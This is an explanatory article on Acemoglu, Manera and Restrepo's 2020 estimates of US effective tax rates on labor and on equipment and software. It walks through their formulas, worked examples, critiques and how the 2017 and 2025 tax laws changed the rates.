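# Effective US tax rates on labor and capital as estimated by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo

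## What did the paper estimate, and how did it arrive at the rate on labor?

An effective tax rate on labor or capital is the share of its return that taxes take between the firm that pays it and the household that receives it. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, estimated one such rate for labor in the United States and another for capital. It appeared in *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity*, a journal of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Acemoglu is an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Manera was then a graduate student. Restrepo was then an assistant professor at Boston University.

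Many tasks can be done by either a worker or a machine, and a firm compares what each would cost, including taxes. If taxes add a lot to the cost of the worker and little to the cost of the machine, some firms will buy machines that are barely better than the people they replace, or even slightly worse. To find out whether US tax law has this effect, one first has to know how heavily it taxes labor and capital.

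### A worker and a machine

Suppose a firm spends $100 on a worker's salary and benefits, and what she receives after tax is worth $74.50 to her. Economists call the $25.50 difference a wedge, and here it means the effective tax rate on labor is 25.5 percent.

Now suppose the firm buys a $1,000 machine that earns $50 a year, net of wear and tear. If investors receive $45 of that after the firm's taxes and their own, the effective tax rate on the machine is 10 percent, measured as a share of the $50 rather than of the machine's total revenue.

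A statutory rate is the percentage written in law, and it applies to the income left after legal deductions. In the years before 2018, the statutory rate on corporate profits was 35 percent, while the effective rate on equipment was around 10 percent. The statutory corporate rate also leaves out the tax that shareholders and lenders pay on their income from the company.

A business's legal form determines how many times its profits are taxed. A C corporation, the usual form for large listed companies, pays corporate income tax, and its owners pay tax again on dividends and capital gains. The profits of a pass-through business (an S corporation, partnership or sole proprietorship) are taxed only as the personal income of its owners.

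The timing of a firm's tax deductions also matters, even when their total is the same, because a dollar of tax saved now is worth more than a dollar saved in eight years. A firm that buys a $1,000 machine ordinarily deducts part of the price from its taxable income each year, and this yearly deduction is called the depreciation allowance. On the simplest schedule, a machine with a ten-year tax life gives an allowance of about $100 a year. Bonus depreciation lets the firm deduct a set share of the cost in the first year and apply the normal schedule to the rest. With a 50 percent bonus, the firm deducts $500 right away and spreads the other $500 over the usual years. Full expensing is a 100 percent bonus, so the firm deducts the whole $1,000 in the year of purchase.

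### The headline figures

| What the firm uses | Effective tax rate |
|---|---|
| Labor | 25.5 percent |
| Labor, counting public benefits lost by taking a job | 33.5 percent |
| Equipment and software, 2000 | about 20 percent |
| Equipment and software, 2010s | about 10 percent |
| Equipment and software, after the 2017 tax law | about 5 percent |

The 2017 tax law, the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act, cut the statutory corporate rate to 21 percent and introduced full expensing for 2018 to 2022. The capital rows cover only equipment and software because these are the kinds of capital used for automation, such as industrial robots, computer-controlled machine tools and office software. Factories and office buildings have a separate effective rate, which was once lower than the rate on equipment and software but is now higher.

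Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020), a summary written before the paper's March 2020 conference, puts labor taxes "above 28.5 percent", which is higher than the figure in the published paper.

### Building the labor rate

The construction starts from what an employer pays. In the model that Acemoglu and colleagues use, a firm hires until the last worker adds as much to output as she costs in total compensation, which is salary plus benefits. The government takes income tax and payroll tax out of the salary. It takes nothing out of the benefits, which here means the employer's contributions to pensions and health insurance. But workers may value these at less than they cost, and the authors count the shortfall as part of the wedge. They write φ for the value that a worker places on a dollar of benefits, so that 1 − φ is the part that goes missing:

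effective tax rate on labor = [salary × (income tax rate + payroll tax rate) + benefits × (1 − φ)] / compensation

The payroll tax rate is 15.3 percent for Social Security and Medicare combined, split equally between employer and employee. The full rate applies only up to a cap on earnings, which was roughly $130,000 when the paper was written. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo use the full rate for everyone on the grounds that most jobs at risk of automation belong to people in the middle of the income distribution. For the income tax, they use the average rate for people below the 95th percentile of income. That rate has stayed near 10 percent in recent years. They set φ to 0.65, based on three studies of how workers value employer-provided benefits.

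Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo list their data sources in the paper's online appendix. Total compensation and employers' pension and health contributions come from the national accounts, average income tax rates by income percentile come from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and each year's payroll tax rates come from the Social Security Administration.

If a job costs the employer $100, with $91 in salary and $9 in benefits, income and payroll tax together take 25.3 percent of the salary, or $23.02. The worker values the benefits at $5.85, which is $3.15 less than they cost. Together these come to $26.17, an effective rate of about 26 percent.

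The published rate of 25.5 percent is slightly lower than the example's result, mainly because "near 10 percent" rounds up the income tax rate. IRS data for 2017 imply an average income tax rate of 9.4 percent for the bottom 95 percent of returns, and with that rate the example gives a little under 25.7 percent. The remaining difference is small enough to come from rounding in the split between salary and benefits.

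In the example, payroll tax contributes about 14 points of the rate, more than half, and income tax around 9. "Tax" is an odd word for the last 3 points, because no government collects them. Counting them is defensible, since employers pay partly in insurance and pensions because the tax code exempts these. Counting only the money that goes to the Treasury gives a rate nearer 22.5 percent.

Acemoglu and colleagues compute salaries as total compensation minus pension and health contributions, so salaries still include the employer's half of the payroll tax. In the example, that half is about $6.50 of the $91, and nobody owes income tax or payroll tax on it. Applying the two rates only to the remaining $84.50 would lower the 26 percent to about 24.5 percent. However, the income tax rate comes from federal returns and so excludes state income taxes, which would raise the labor rate if included.

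### Benefits lost by taking a job

Someone who finds work may lose public benefits as well as pay tax. Cash transfers and tax credits shrink as income rises, and fewer people draw disability or unemployment insurance when jobs are plentiful. For a worker deciding whether to take a job, losing $1,000 in benefits is much like paying $1,000 in tax.

To quantify this, Acemoglu and colleagues use a 2018 study by Benjamin Austin, Edward Glaeser and Lawrence Summers, who estimated that public spending rose by $4,900 a year when a person went out of work between 2010 and 2016. That is roughly 8 percent of average annual compensation, and adding 8 points to 25.5 percent gives the upper figure of 33.5 percent.

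The $4,900 average combines a cost of $2,300 a year for the short-term unemployed with $6,300 for people in long-term nonemployment, according to Austin, Glaeser and Summers. Measured against the same average compensation, these amounts would add about 4 and 10 points, giving a labor rate of about 29 to 36 percent. Average compensation is a doubtful basis for comparison, because people who move in and out of work tend to earn less. For a job that costs the employer $30,000, a loss of $4,900 is 16 percent. So the 8 points are probably too low for badly paid workers with access to benefits, and too high for well-paid workers who would qualify for little. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo keep 25.5 percent as their baseline and use 33.5 percent as a robustness check, which is the cautious choice for a paper arguing that taxes on labor are too high.

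### How the choices hold up

The income tax in the formula is an average rate, total tax divided by total income. Economists usually want marginal rates, the tax on the next dollar, because these affect the next decision. US income tax rates rise with income, so most people pay a higher rate on an extra dollar than on their income as a whole, and using a marginal rate would raise the estimated tax rate on labor.

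Whether the marginal or the average rate is more accurate depends on the decision being made. For a worker considering an extra hour of overtime, the marginal rate is the right one. When a machine replaces a whole job, all the tax on that job is lost, including the part that fell in the lowest brackets, so the average rate is more accurate. The average rate fits less well for the second earner in a couple filing jointly, whose first dollar is already in the partner's bracket. The paper's model does not separate hours from jobs, so neither rate is simply correct.

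Income tax rates also vary widely around the average. The bottom half of filers paid an average income tax of 4.0 percent in 2017, according to the IRS's *Individual Income Tax Shares, Tax Year 2017* (2020). Using that rate in the formula gives a labor tax rate of about 21 percent. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that republishes IRS tables, reports that filers between the 90th and 95th percentiles paid 14.2 percent in 2023, which gives a labor rate of about 30 percent. Warehouse workers and accountants, who may both be at risk of automation, therefore face different tax wedges.

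Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo used income tax data that end in 2017, before that year's tax law cut both personal and corporate income taxes. The Tax Foundation's 2018 figures imply an average income tax rate of 8.3 percent for the bottom 95 percent of returns, which lowers the labor rate by about one percentage point. The change is small next to the fall in the capital rate, but comparing the 5 percent rate for equipment and software with the 25.5 percent rate for labor still mixes a rate from after the law with one from before it.

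Leaving out the top 5 percent barely changes the effective rate on labor. High earners pay more income tax on each dollar but less payroll tax, because of the cap. Acemoglu and colleagues report that including everyone raises the average income tax rate to about 14.6 percent and lowers the average payroll tax rate to about 10 percent. The two rates then sum to 24.6 percent instead of 25.3 percent.

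The treatment of payroll tax is more open to question. Part of what a worker pays into Social Security comes back as a larger pension, and to the extent that she values this, the payment is closer to forced saving than to a tax. The formula gives no credit for that value, which seems inconsistent with counting an employer's pension contribution as worth 65 cents on the dollar. The right amount of credit is hard to determine, since Social Security pensions rise less than in proportion to contributions, and an extra year of work does not usually increase Medicare benefits. In the worked example, every 10 cents of value that workers place on a dollar of payroll tax lowers the labor rate by about 1.4 points. At 65 cents, the same as for private benefits, the rate would be roughly 17 percent. That is surely too much credit, but it shows that this assumption affects the result more than the choice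 of income tax average does.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo also check their rates against the revenue that governments collect. Taxing labor income at 25.5 percent and net capital income at 10 percent would raise 18.6 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). Personal income taxes, corporate taxes and Social Security contributions averaged 18.7 percent over 1981 to 2018. The match is a little lucky, because the labor rate includes 3 points for undervalued benefits, which bring in no revenue. Without those points, predicted revenue drops by nearly 2 percent of GDP. The match is still good evidence that the labor rate is roughly the right size. It is much weaker evidence about the capital rate, because net capital income is only about a quarter of total income in their calibration. Halving the capital rate from 10 to 5 percent would lower predicted revenue by little more than 1 percent of GDP.

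## How is the effective tax rate on capital calculated?

Firms record what they pay a worker, but they have no comparable record of what their latest machine earns. A company's accounts show its profit as a whole, not how much one more machine tool added to it. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore have to infer that number. They define the effective tax rate on capital as follows:

1 / (1 − effective tax rate) = (marginal product − depreciation) / investors' after-tax return

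The marginal product is what one more dollar of capital adds to the firm's yearly output. Depreciation is the value the asset loses in a year from wear and from any fall in the price of new assets of the same type. For the $1,000 machine described earlier, the ratio is 50/45, or 1/0.9, which gives the same 10 percent.

### Inferring what a machine earns

The method comes from Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson's *Tax Policy and Investment Behavior* (1967). A firm keeps buying machines as long as the next one will earn more than it costs to own. Each extra machine adds a little less than the one before, so the firm stops when the amount added by the last one, its marginal product, equals the user cost of capital. The user cost is what an asset must earn each year before tax to cover depreciation, taxes and the return that investors require. Jorgenson and Siebert (1968), in *Optimal Capital Accumulation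 and Corporate Investment Behavior*, treat this cost as an implicit rent that a firm pays itself for the capital it owns.

The user cost depends on tax rates, interest rates and depreciation, which economists can look up or estimate. The method assumes that firms invest until the return on their last machine equals the user cost. A firm that cannot raise the money stops earlier, so its last machine earns more than the user cost.

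For a C corporation that pays for the machine with shareholders' money (equity), the formula is:

user cost = (1 − α × τc) / (1 − τc) × (re + δ)

Here τc is the corporate tax rate, re is the return that shareholders require before their own taxes, and δ is depreciation. The allowance value, α, is the present value of the depreciation allowances on one dollar of investment. Without a corporate tax, the fraction equals 1 and the machine has to earn only re + δ. The tax raises the required earnings because the firm keeps only 1 − τc of each dollar it earns. The allowances lower them because the firm gets back α × τc of the purchase price through smaller tax bills.

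Shareholders then pay tax at a rate τe and keep re × (1 − τe). Putting both pieces into the definition gives the effective rate, τk:

1 / (1 − τk) = (user cost − δ) / [re × (1 − τe)]

If the corporation borrows instead, it can deduct the interest from its taxable income, so a dollar of interest costs it 1 − τc dollars. In the formula for the user cost, re becomes rb × (1 − τc), where rb is the interest rate. The investors are now bondholders, who keep rb × (1 − τb) after paying tax at their rate, τb.

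For a pass-through business, the owner's personal tax rate replaces τc. With equity finance, there is no second layer of tax. With debt, the owner deducts the interest and the bondholder pays tax on it.

### What full expensing does to the formulas

Under full expensing, α equals 1, so the fraction in the user cost becomes (1 − τc) / (1 − τc), which is also 1. The corporate tax cancels out, and an equity-financed C corporation faces only the shareholder's tax, τe. An equity-financed pass-through business has no shareholder tax, so its effective rate is zero.

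If a firm with a 35 percent tax rate buys a $1,000 machine and deducts the full price immediately, it saves $350 in tax and puts up only $650 of its own money. It later pays tax on what the machine earns and keeps 65 percent. Because the firm paid 65 percent of the price and keeps 65 percent of the earnings, its rate of return is the same as without the tax.

Debt adds the interest deduction on top of this. The machine now has to earn only rb × (1 − τc) after depreciation, which is less than the interest itself, and the effective rate works out as:

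τk = (τb − τc) / (1 − τc)

This rate is negative whenever the bondholder's tax rate is below the corporate rate. A negative rate is a subsidy, because investors receive more after tax than the machine earns before tax. Acemoglu and colleagues give the approximation τb − τc, which understates the subsidy. With a corporate rate of 35 percent and their bondholder rate of 16.84 percent, the approximation gives −18 percent, while the full formula gives −28 percent.

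For pass-through businesses, the effective tax rate on debt-financed capital can be positive or negative, depending on the tax rate the owners pay on profits. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo put the tax on pass-throughs' bondholders at 23.25 percent. Partners and sole proprietors pay about 14.6 percent on their profits, so under full expensing their debt-financed machines would be taxed at about 10 percent. Owners of S corporations pay about 27 percent, so the rate on their machines would be about −5 percent.

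### The allowance value and the tax schedules

α is the sum of the shares of the purchase price that the firm can deduct each year, each discounted back to the date of purchase. The shares come from the tax schedules. The IRS assigns each kind of asset a class life, which is the number of years over which the firm deducts the asset's cost.

The straight-line method spreads the cost evenly over those years. The declining-balance method shifts deductions to earlier years. Under the 200 percent version, which applies to class lives of ten years or less, the firm applies twice the straight-line rate to the cost it has not yet deducted. Assets with class lives between ten and twenty years get a 150 percent version, and longer-lived assets such as office buildings must use the straight-line method.

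Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with a ten-year machine bought in the middle of a year. The firm deducts 10 percent of the price in the first year, which counts as half a year. It then deducts 20 percent of the remaining balance each year, which comes to 18 percent of the price in year two, 14.4 percent in year three, and so on down to 7.4 percent in year six. In year seven, the firm switches to the straight-line method, which spreads the remaining balance evenly over the four and a half years left, because this gives a deduction of 6.55 percent of the price instead of 5.9 percent.

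At a discount rate of 4.36 percent, the allowance value of this schedule is about 0.86, compared with 0.81 for straight-line depreciation alone. Under the same rules, the value for a seven-year machine is about 0.90. A 50 percent depreciation bonus raises that to 0.95, because half the cost is deducted immediately and so is not discounted.

If the tax code let firms deduct exactly the value their machines lose each year, α for equipment would be about 0.76. With stable machine prices, a 35 percent corporate tax would then take exactly 35 percent of the net return. US depreciation schedules are more generous than this, even without bonus depreciation.

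The paper's general formula for α works only if each year's allowance is a share of the cost not yet deducted, but the IRS tables give shares of the original price. Someone repeating the calculation with the unconverted IRS percentages would wrongly get 0.61 for a seven-year machine, or 0.71 with a 50 percent bonus. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo report values close to 1 for the 2010s, so they probably did not make this mistake.

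### Where the numbers come from

The paper measures the corporate rate as an average, dividing the corporate tax actually paid by C corporations' profits. Tax revenue and total corporate profits come from the national accounts. Profits are net of the depreciation allowances that firms claim for tax purposes. The share of profits that belongs to C corporations comes from IRS data, and it fell from 93 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2018 as more businesses became S corporations. The resulting rate, which includes federal, state and local taxes, was 25 percent in 1981, 35 percent in 2000 and 17.5 percent in 2018.

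The shareholder rate has stayed near 15 percent. It is low partly because households directly own only 37 percent of corporate equity, and partly because some owners hold their shares until death, so nobody pays income tax on those gains. With recent inputs, the formula in the main text gives only about 7 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues explain in the online appendix that they also count payouts from funds and retirement accounts. This raises the share of profits taxed as ordinary income to 48 percent, which, at an average tax rate of 24 percent, contributes 11.5 percentage points to the shareholder rate.

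The bondholder rate uses estimates from the Congressional Budget Office. Households directly hold 52.3 percent of C corporations' bonds and pay 27.4 percent tax on the interest. Tax is deferred on the income from another 14.9 percent of the bonds, and the income from the rest faces no further tax. Applying the overall average rate to the deferred part gives a bondholder rate of 16.84 percent.

| Input | Value | Basis |
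|---|---|---|
| Real return on equity | 4.36 percent | S&P 500 share index, 1957–2018 |
| Real return on debt | 4.21 percent | top-rated corporate bonds, 1981–2017 |
| Depreciation of equipment | 13.9 percent a year | national accounts |
| Depreciation of software | 23.4 percent a year | national accounts |
| Price change of equipment | −1 percent a year | national accounts |
| Price change of software | −1.6 percent a year | national accounts |

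Matching assets to tax schedules takes some guesswork. The national accounts sort equipment by type, such as "special industry machinery", while the IRS often sets class lives by industry. Knitting machines, for example, have a class life of five years, and machines for making tobacco products have a class life of seven. To connect the two systems, Acemoglu and colleagues looked up which producer prices government statisticians use for each type of equipment. The prices used for special industry machinery include those of textile machinery, so they matched it to the IRS classes for textiles, among others. They then gave each type the most common class life among its matches, which is seven years for special industry machinery. They made an exception for fabricated metal products, following an earlier study in using seven years instead of the twenty this method gave.

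### A seven-year machine, worked through

Suppose a C corporation buys a $1,000 machine with a seven-year class life when the corporate rate is 35 percent. The allowance value is 0.90. In a year, the machine loses 13.9 percent of its value to wear and equipment prices fall 1 percent, so depreciation is $147.61. The effective rates below are illustrations calculated from the paper's inputs and do not appear in the paper.

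| Finance and tax schedule | Must earn before tax | After depreciation | Investors keep | Effective tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity, normal schedule | $201.51 | $53.90 | $37.06 | 31 percent |
| Debt, normal schedule | $184.40 | $36.79 | $35.01 | 5 percent |
| Equity, full expensing | $191.21 | $43.60 | $37.06 | 15 percent |
| Debt, full expensing | $174.98 | $27.37 | $35.01 | −28 percent |

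In the first row, the fraction in the user cost is (1 − 0.90 × 0.35) / 0.65, or about 1.054. Multiplying it by the sum of the 4.36 percent return and 14.761 percent depreciation gives required earnings of $201.51 on a $1,000 investment. Subtracting depreciation leaves a net return of $53.90. Shareholders need $43.60 of that before their own tax and keep $37.06 after it. The corporate tax takes the other $10.30, about 19 percent of the net return, which is a little over half its stated rate of 35 percent.

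Under the same tax law, the effective tax rate on a machine is 31 percent if shareholders finance it and 5 percent if lenders do.

The effective rate also depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Acemoglu and colleagues mention an alternative that divides the tax by the machine's gross return, before depreciation, which lowers the rate from 31 percent to about 8 percent. Neither figure is wrong, but the paper has to use the net rate because its estimates of how capital supply responds to taxes also refer to net returns.

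### Averaging into one rate

Acemoglu and colleagues average these rates in steps to get a single rate for equipment. Within each legal form, they weight the debt and equity rates by how much of each kind of finance those businesses have. They then average across legal forms, weighting by share of net business income, and across types of equipment, weighting by how much firms invest in each. They calculate the rate for software the same way.

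Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo also recalculate the rate as if firms financed everything with equity. For equipment and software in the 2010s, this raises the rate from 10 percent to 12 percent. The increase is surprisingly small, given that the rates for equity and debt were 26 percentage points apart in the earlier example.

In the paper's inputs for 2011, the average corporate tax rate is 26.4 percent and the shareholder rate is 11.8 percent. With the 50 percent bonus depreciation that applied for most of the decade, equity-financed equipment faces a rate of about 18 percent in a C corporation but only 4 to 6 percent in a pass-through business. If the equipment is split evenly between the two, the average is roughly 12 percent. Debt lowers the rate for C corporations, to about −2 percent on the debt-financed share. It raises the rate for pass-throughs, because bondholders pay more tax on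 the interest than the owners would on the same income from equity, and this partly offsets the reduction for C corporations.

### Average rates in place of marginal ones

The choice between average and marginal rates matters for capital as well as for labor. The average corporate rate covers all of a company's profits, while the marginal rate applies to the earnings from one more machine. A company can pay little on average because of tax credits or past losses and still owe the full statutory rate on its next dollar of profit. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that their average rates can be interpreted as averages of the marginal rates that different firms face.

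Using an average corporate rate that is too low understates the effective tax rate on equity-financed capital and overstates the rate on debt-financed capital. In the worked example, lowering the corporate rate from 35 to 25 percent reduces the equity rate from 31 to 26 percent but raises the debt rate from 5 to 7 percent, because the interest deduction is worth less.

A related problem is that the profits in the denominator include interest paid to lenders, which corporations deduct before calculating their tax. The deduction thus lowers the average rate, and the debt formula then subtracts it a second time.

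In a comment published with the paper, the economist Eric Zwick raises a concern about bonus depreciation. It reduces tax revenue when firms invest and raises it later, when they have fewer deductions left, so one year's revenue can be a poor guide to the tax on an investment over its whole life. The paper's profit measure reduces this problem, because the larger deductions shrink profits as well as revenue, but does not eliminate it.

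### Real interest rates and nominal deductions

Tax law fixes depreciation allowances in dollars at the time of purchase and does not raise them with inflation. An allowance of $100 due in five years will buy less than $100 does today, so its present value should reflect a nominal interest rate, which includes inflation. Both returns that Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo list are net of inflation. Their formulas therefore imply that α is too high, although this is an inference that the paper does not discuss.

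Tideman (1976), in *Measuring the Cost of Capital Services*, a paper for the US Treasury, criticized the Hall–Jorgenson formula for not separating the real discount rate for a machine's future services from the nominal discount rate for its depreciation allowances. *Inflation and the User Cost of Capital*, by Cohen, Hassett and Hubbard, describes tax rules written in nominal terms as one of the main ways expected inflation affects the real economy.

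With 2 percent inflation, the allowance value of the seven-year machine falls from 0.90 to about 0.86, which raises the effective tax rate on equity from 31 to about 36 percent.

For debt, a second omission has the opposite effect. Firms deduct all the interest they pay, including the part that only compensates lenders for inflation. At 2 percent inflation, deducting that part cuts the real after-tax cost of borrowing in the example from 2.7 to 2.0 percent. Bondholders also pay tax on the inflation part, which offsets some of this benefit. With all these corrections, the rate on the debt-financed machine stays at roughly 5 percent.

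So under the normal depreciation schedule, the paper's method probably understates the tax on equity-financed equipment and is about right for debt-financed equipment. With full expensing, α is 1 at any discount rate, so the equity error disappears. The interest deduction still affects the tax on debt-financed equipment, and in the example 2 percent inflation would raise the subsidy to debt from 28 to about 55 percent.

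## Why did the rate on capital fall, and where does it stand now?

Between 2000 and 2018, the effective tax rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 percent to about 5 percent. Congress let firms deduct the cost of machines sooner, and corporations began paying a smaller share of their profits in tax. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the fall from 20 to 10 percent about equally to these two changes. The further drop to 5 percent came almost entirely from faster deductions.

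### Two decades of bonus depreciation

Bonus depreciation began as a temporary stimulus. A 2002 law let firms deduct 30 percent of the cost of new equipment immediately, and a 2003 law raised the share to 50 percent through 2004. The bonus then lapsed for three years. Congress revived it at 50 percent in 2008 and kept extending it until 2017, allowing full expensing from September 2010 through 2011. The 2017 tax law restored full expensing for 2018 to 2022. Most assets with a class life under twenty years qualified, but office buildings and factories did not, so by 2018 they faced a higher effective rate than equipment and software.

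The table applies each rule to the seven-year machine from the previous section, with equity finance and the corporate rate held at 35 percent.

| Bonus | In force | Allowance value | Effective tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2000–2001, 2005–2007 | 0.90 | 31 percent |
| 30 percent | 2002–2003 | 0.93 | 27 percent |
| 50 percent | 2004, most of 2008–2017 | 0.95 | 24 percent |
| 100 percent | September 2010–2011, 2018–2022 | 1 | 15 percent |

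Acemoglu and colleagues assume that firms always expect the current rules to last, although most of these laws had an end date. Their effective rates therefore leave out the extra incentive to buy a machine before the bonus expires and its after-tax cost rises.

### How much of the fall came from allowances?

To separate the two causes, Acemoglu and colleagues recalculated the effective rates with the treatment of allowances held as it was in 2000 and everything else following its actual path. The rate on equipment and software then falls only about half as far, so more generous allowances account for around 5 of the 10 points. The paper overstates this result by describing the decline as "mostly" due to the allowances.

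How much of the fall is credited to each cause depends on which one is held fixed, because an early deduction is worth more when the tax rate is high. If the seven-year machine gets a 50 percent bonus and the corporate rate falls from 35 to 26.4 percent, the machine's effective rate drops from 31 to 21 percent. Without the bonus it would drop only to 27 percent, so on the paper's method the bonus explains a little over 5 of the 10 points. If the corporate rate stayed at 35 percent, the bonus alone would lower the effective rate to 24 percent, a drop of 7 points.

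Changes outside corporate tax also contributed to the other half of the fall. The tax rate on shareholders dipped from about 15 to 12.5 percent during the 2000s. A growing share of business profits also came from pass-through businesses, which usually face a lower rate on equity-financed machines.

### Why did corporations pay less than 35 percent?

Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the falling tax on C corporations' profits to cuts in the statutory rate, but that cannot be right for most of the period. The average corporate tax rate fell from 35 percent in 2000 to 26.4 percent in 2011, even though the statutory rate stayed at 35 percent until 2018. The paper cites a separate estimate from tax returns of 23 percent for 2011, so the low level is probably real.

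Several causes are well known, though the paper does not measure them. From 2005, manufacturers and some other producers could deduct part of their domestic profits. By 2010 this deduction had reached 9 percent, which cut the tax rate on those profits to about 32 percent. In 2011, many companies were still using losses from the recession to reduce their taxable profits. Multinationals could also postpone US tax on profits they kept abroad. But the paper's profit figure covers domestic business, so profits shifted abroad are largely missing from both the tax and the profits used to calculate the rate. Profit shifting may therefore explain less of the fall than one would expect.

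Bonus depreciation may be another cause, since it shifts tax revenue between years. In *Comments on "Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?"*, Zwick (2020) worries that Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's effective rates miss the later payments, but subtracting tax depreciation from profits addresses much of this concern.

What remains of the problem comes from interest, which companies deduct but which the paper leaves in profits. Take a corporation that earns $100 before depreciation and pays $15 in interest:

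| Year | Tax depreciation | Tax at 35 percent | Profits as the paper measures them | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $40 | $15.75 | $60 | 26 percent |
| Bonus | $60 | $8.75 | $40 | 22 percent |
| Payback | $20 | $22.75 | $80 | 28 percent |

The statutory tax rate is the same in all three years, but the measured average rate varies by several percentage points. Because full expensing was allowed in 2011, that year's 26.4 percent is probably somewhat lower than the tax rate on a machine over its whole life.

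### The two parts of the 2017 law

The lower corporate rate and full expensing had very different effects on new equipment. The next table shows each effect separately for the seven-year machine, using the average corporate rates for 2011 and 2018 and a shareholder rate of 15 percent.

| Depreciation rule | Average corporate rate | Effective rate, equity | Effective rate, debt |
|---|---|---|---|
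| 50 percent bonus | 26.4 percent | 21 percent | −2 percent |
| 50 percent bonus | 17.5 percent | 19 percent | 5 percent |
| Full expensing | 26.4 percent | 15 percent | −13 percent |
| Full expensing | 17.5 percent | 15 percent | −1 percent |

With equity finance, full expensing alone lowers the effective tax rate from 21 to 15 percent. The lower corporate rate then has no further effect, because expensing has already canceled out the corporate tax. With debt finance, the lower corporate rate makes the interest deduction less valuable and shrinks the subsidy from 13 percent to 1 percent. This leaves the effective tax rate on debt-financed machines about the same as before the two changes.

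The same logic applies to pass-through businesses, whose owners got a 20 percent deduction on certain business income in 2017. Permanent bonus depreciation already lowers these firms' cost of capital, so the deduction adds little at the margin, according to the Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions*.

The rate cut still benefited companies by lowering the tax on income from machines they already owned, on new buildings, and on profits above the normal return, such as those from a patent. But it cost the government far more than the depreciation changes did. In the version of the comment printed with Acemoglu and colleagues' paper, Zwick cites the official estimate by Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, which puts the ten-year cost of the depreciation changes at less than a tenth of the cost of the corporate rate cut. Yet the depreciation changes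 accounted for nearly all of the reduction in the tax on new equipment. Their cost looks low partly because the government recovers some of the lost revenue later.

### How much is an earlier deduction worth?

Zwick's broader criticism is that bonus depreciation only brings deductions forward, which is worth little when interest rates are low. Bonus depreciation should therefore have little effect on the aggregate effective tax rate.

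The allowance value α that Acemoglu and colleagues use already reflects this, since it measures only the gain from deducting the cost sooner. Full expensing raises α for the seven-year machine from 0.90 to 1, which is worth $35 on a $1,000 purchase at a 35 percent corporate rate.

The $35 lowers the user cost, the amount that the machine must earn each year, from $201.51 to $191.21. That is a cut of only about 5 percent, which is the small subsidy Zwick describes. The same $10 a year halves the paper's effective tax rate, from 31 to 15 percent, because that rate leaves out the nearly $148 of earnings that just replaces the value the machine loses, and compares the tax with the remaining $50 or so.

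A firm choosing between a machine and a worker compares their full costs, so the 5 percent figure better indicates how much full expensing affects that choice.

Low interest rates weaken the effect of bonus depreciation on the user cost, but they do not by themselves make the effective tax rate insensitive to it. Suppose investors require 2 percent instead of 4.36 percent, and firms also discount their deductions at 2 percent. The normal depreciation schedule is then worth 0.95, and full expensing cuts the user cost by only 2.6 percent. The effective tax rate still falls from 31 to 15 percent, because it measures the tax as a share of the return, and lower interest rates shrink both.

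Zwick's conclusion is better supported if firms discount deductions at a lower rate than the return their investors require. This is plausible because a profitable company's deductions are much more certain than the earnings from its next machine. With deductions discounted at 2 percent and a required return of 4.36 percent, the effective rate is 24 percent under the normal depreciation schedule, and full expensing lowers it by 9 points instead of 16. If that is the right way to discount, the paper overstates how much bonus depreciation reduced the tax on capital.

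For firms short of cash, an immediate deduction may be worth more than these calculations imply. Zwick makes this exception too, citing earlier research with James Mahon.

### Was capital taxed less in the early 1980s?

The year 2000 is a high starting point for measuring the fall, because there was no bonus depreciation then and the average corporate tax rate had risen from 25 percent in 1981 to 35 percent. Recent rates look less unusual when compared with those from earlier years.

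From 1981 to 1986, firms could claim an investment tax credit, which reduces the tax owed rather than taxable income. In conference slides titled *Discussion of "Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?"*, Zwick (2020) noted that the draft seemed to omit this credit from its rates for the early 1980s. The formulas in the published paper have no term for it either. In Zwick's view, the credit, fast depreciation and generous treatment of losses together favored capital more than the recent bonus depreciation laws did.

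The investment tax credit was 10 percent for most equipment, or $100 on a $1,000 machine, while full expensing adds $35 at a 35 percent corporate rate. Inflation worked in the other direction by eroding the value of later depreciation allowances, a point that also appears in the slides. It is unclear how the two periods compare overall. The paper's rates for the early 1980s are probably too high, but the fall since 2000 does not depend on them.

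### The rate in late 2026

The 5 percent figure is roughly right again, after several years in which it was too low. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) reports that bonus depreciation fell to 80 percent in 2023, 60 percent in 2024 and 40 percent in 2025, and would have disappeared in 2027, but that the One Big Beautiful Bill Act permanently restored full expensing in July 2025. Full expensing covers assets that firms acquired from mid-January 2025, according to Thomson Reuters.

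Through 2021, firms could immediately deduct the cost of software they developed themselves, but from 2022 they had to spread the deduction over five years. With equity finance and a 21 percent corporate rate, that change would raise the effective rate on such software from 15 to about 28 percent under the paper's other assumptions. The 2025 law restored the immediate deduction for domestic research and software development. The paper's figures omit the earlier immediate deduction because Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo assign in-house software a fifteen-year schedule in the *Appendix* to the working paper.

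The Congressional Research Service estimates the following effective rates, using a typical mix of debt and equity:

| Asset and owner | 2025 rules before the new law | New law |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment, C corporations | 10.8 percent | 3.3 percent |
| Equipment, pass-through businesses | 8.2 percent | −2.9 percent |
| Prepackaged software, C corporations | 20.2 percent | 1.8 percent |
| Custom software, C corporations | 13.3 percent | 1.8 percent |

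By early 2025, the rate on equipment was back near its level in the 2010s, and the rate on software was higher. The new law cut the rate on corporate equipment by more than two-thirds, but the user cost of that equipment fell by only 2.5 percent. A $1,000 machine that previously had to earn $189 a year now has to earn about $184.

The law also extended full expensing to factory buildings, which lowered their rate in C corporations from 23.5 to 1.8 percent, slightly below the rate on equipment. Office buildings did not qualify, and the rate on commercial buildings is still about 22 percent.

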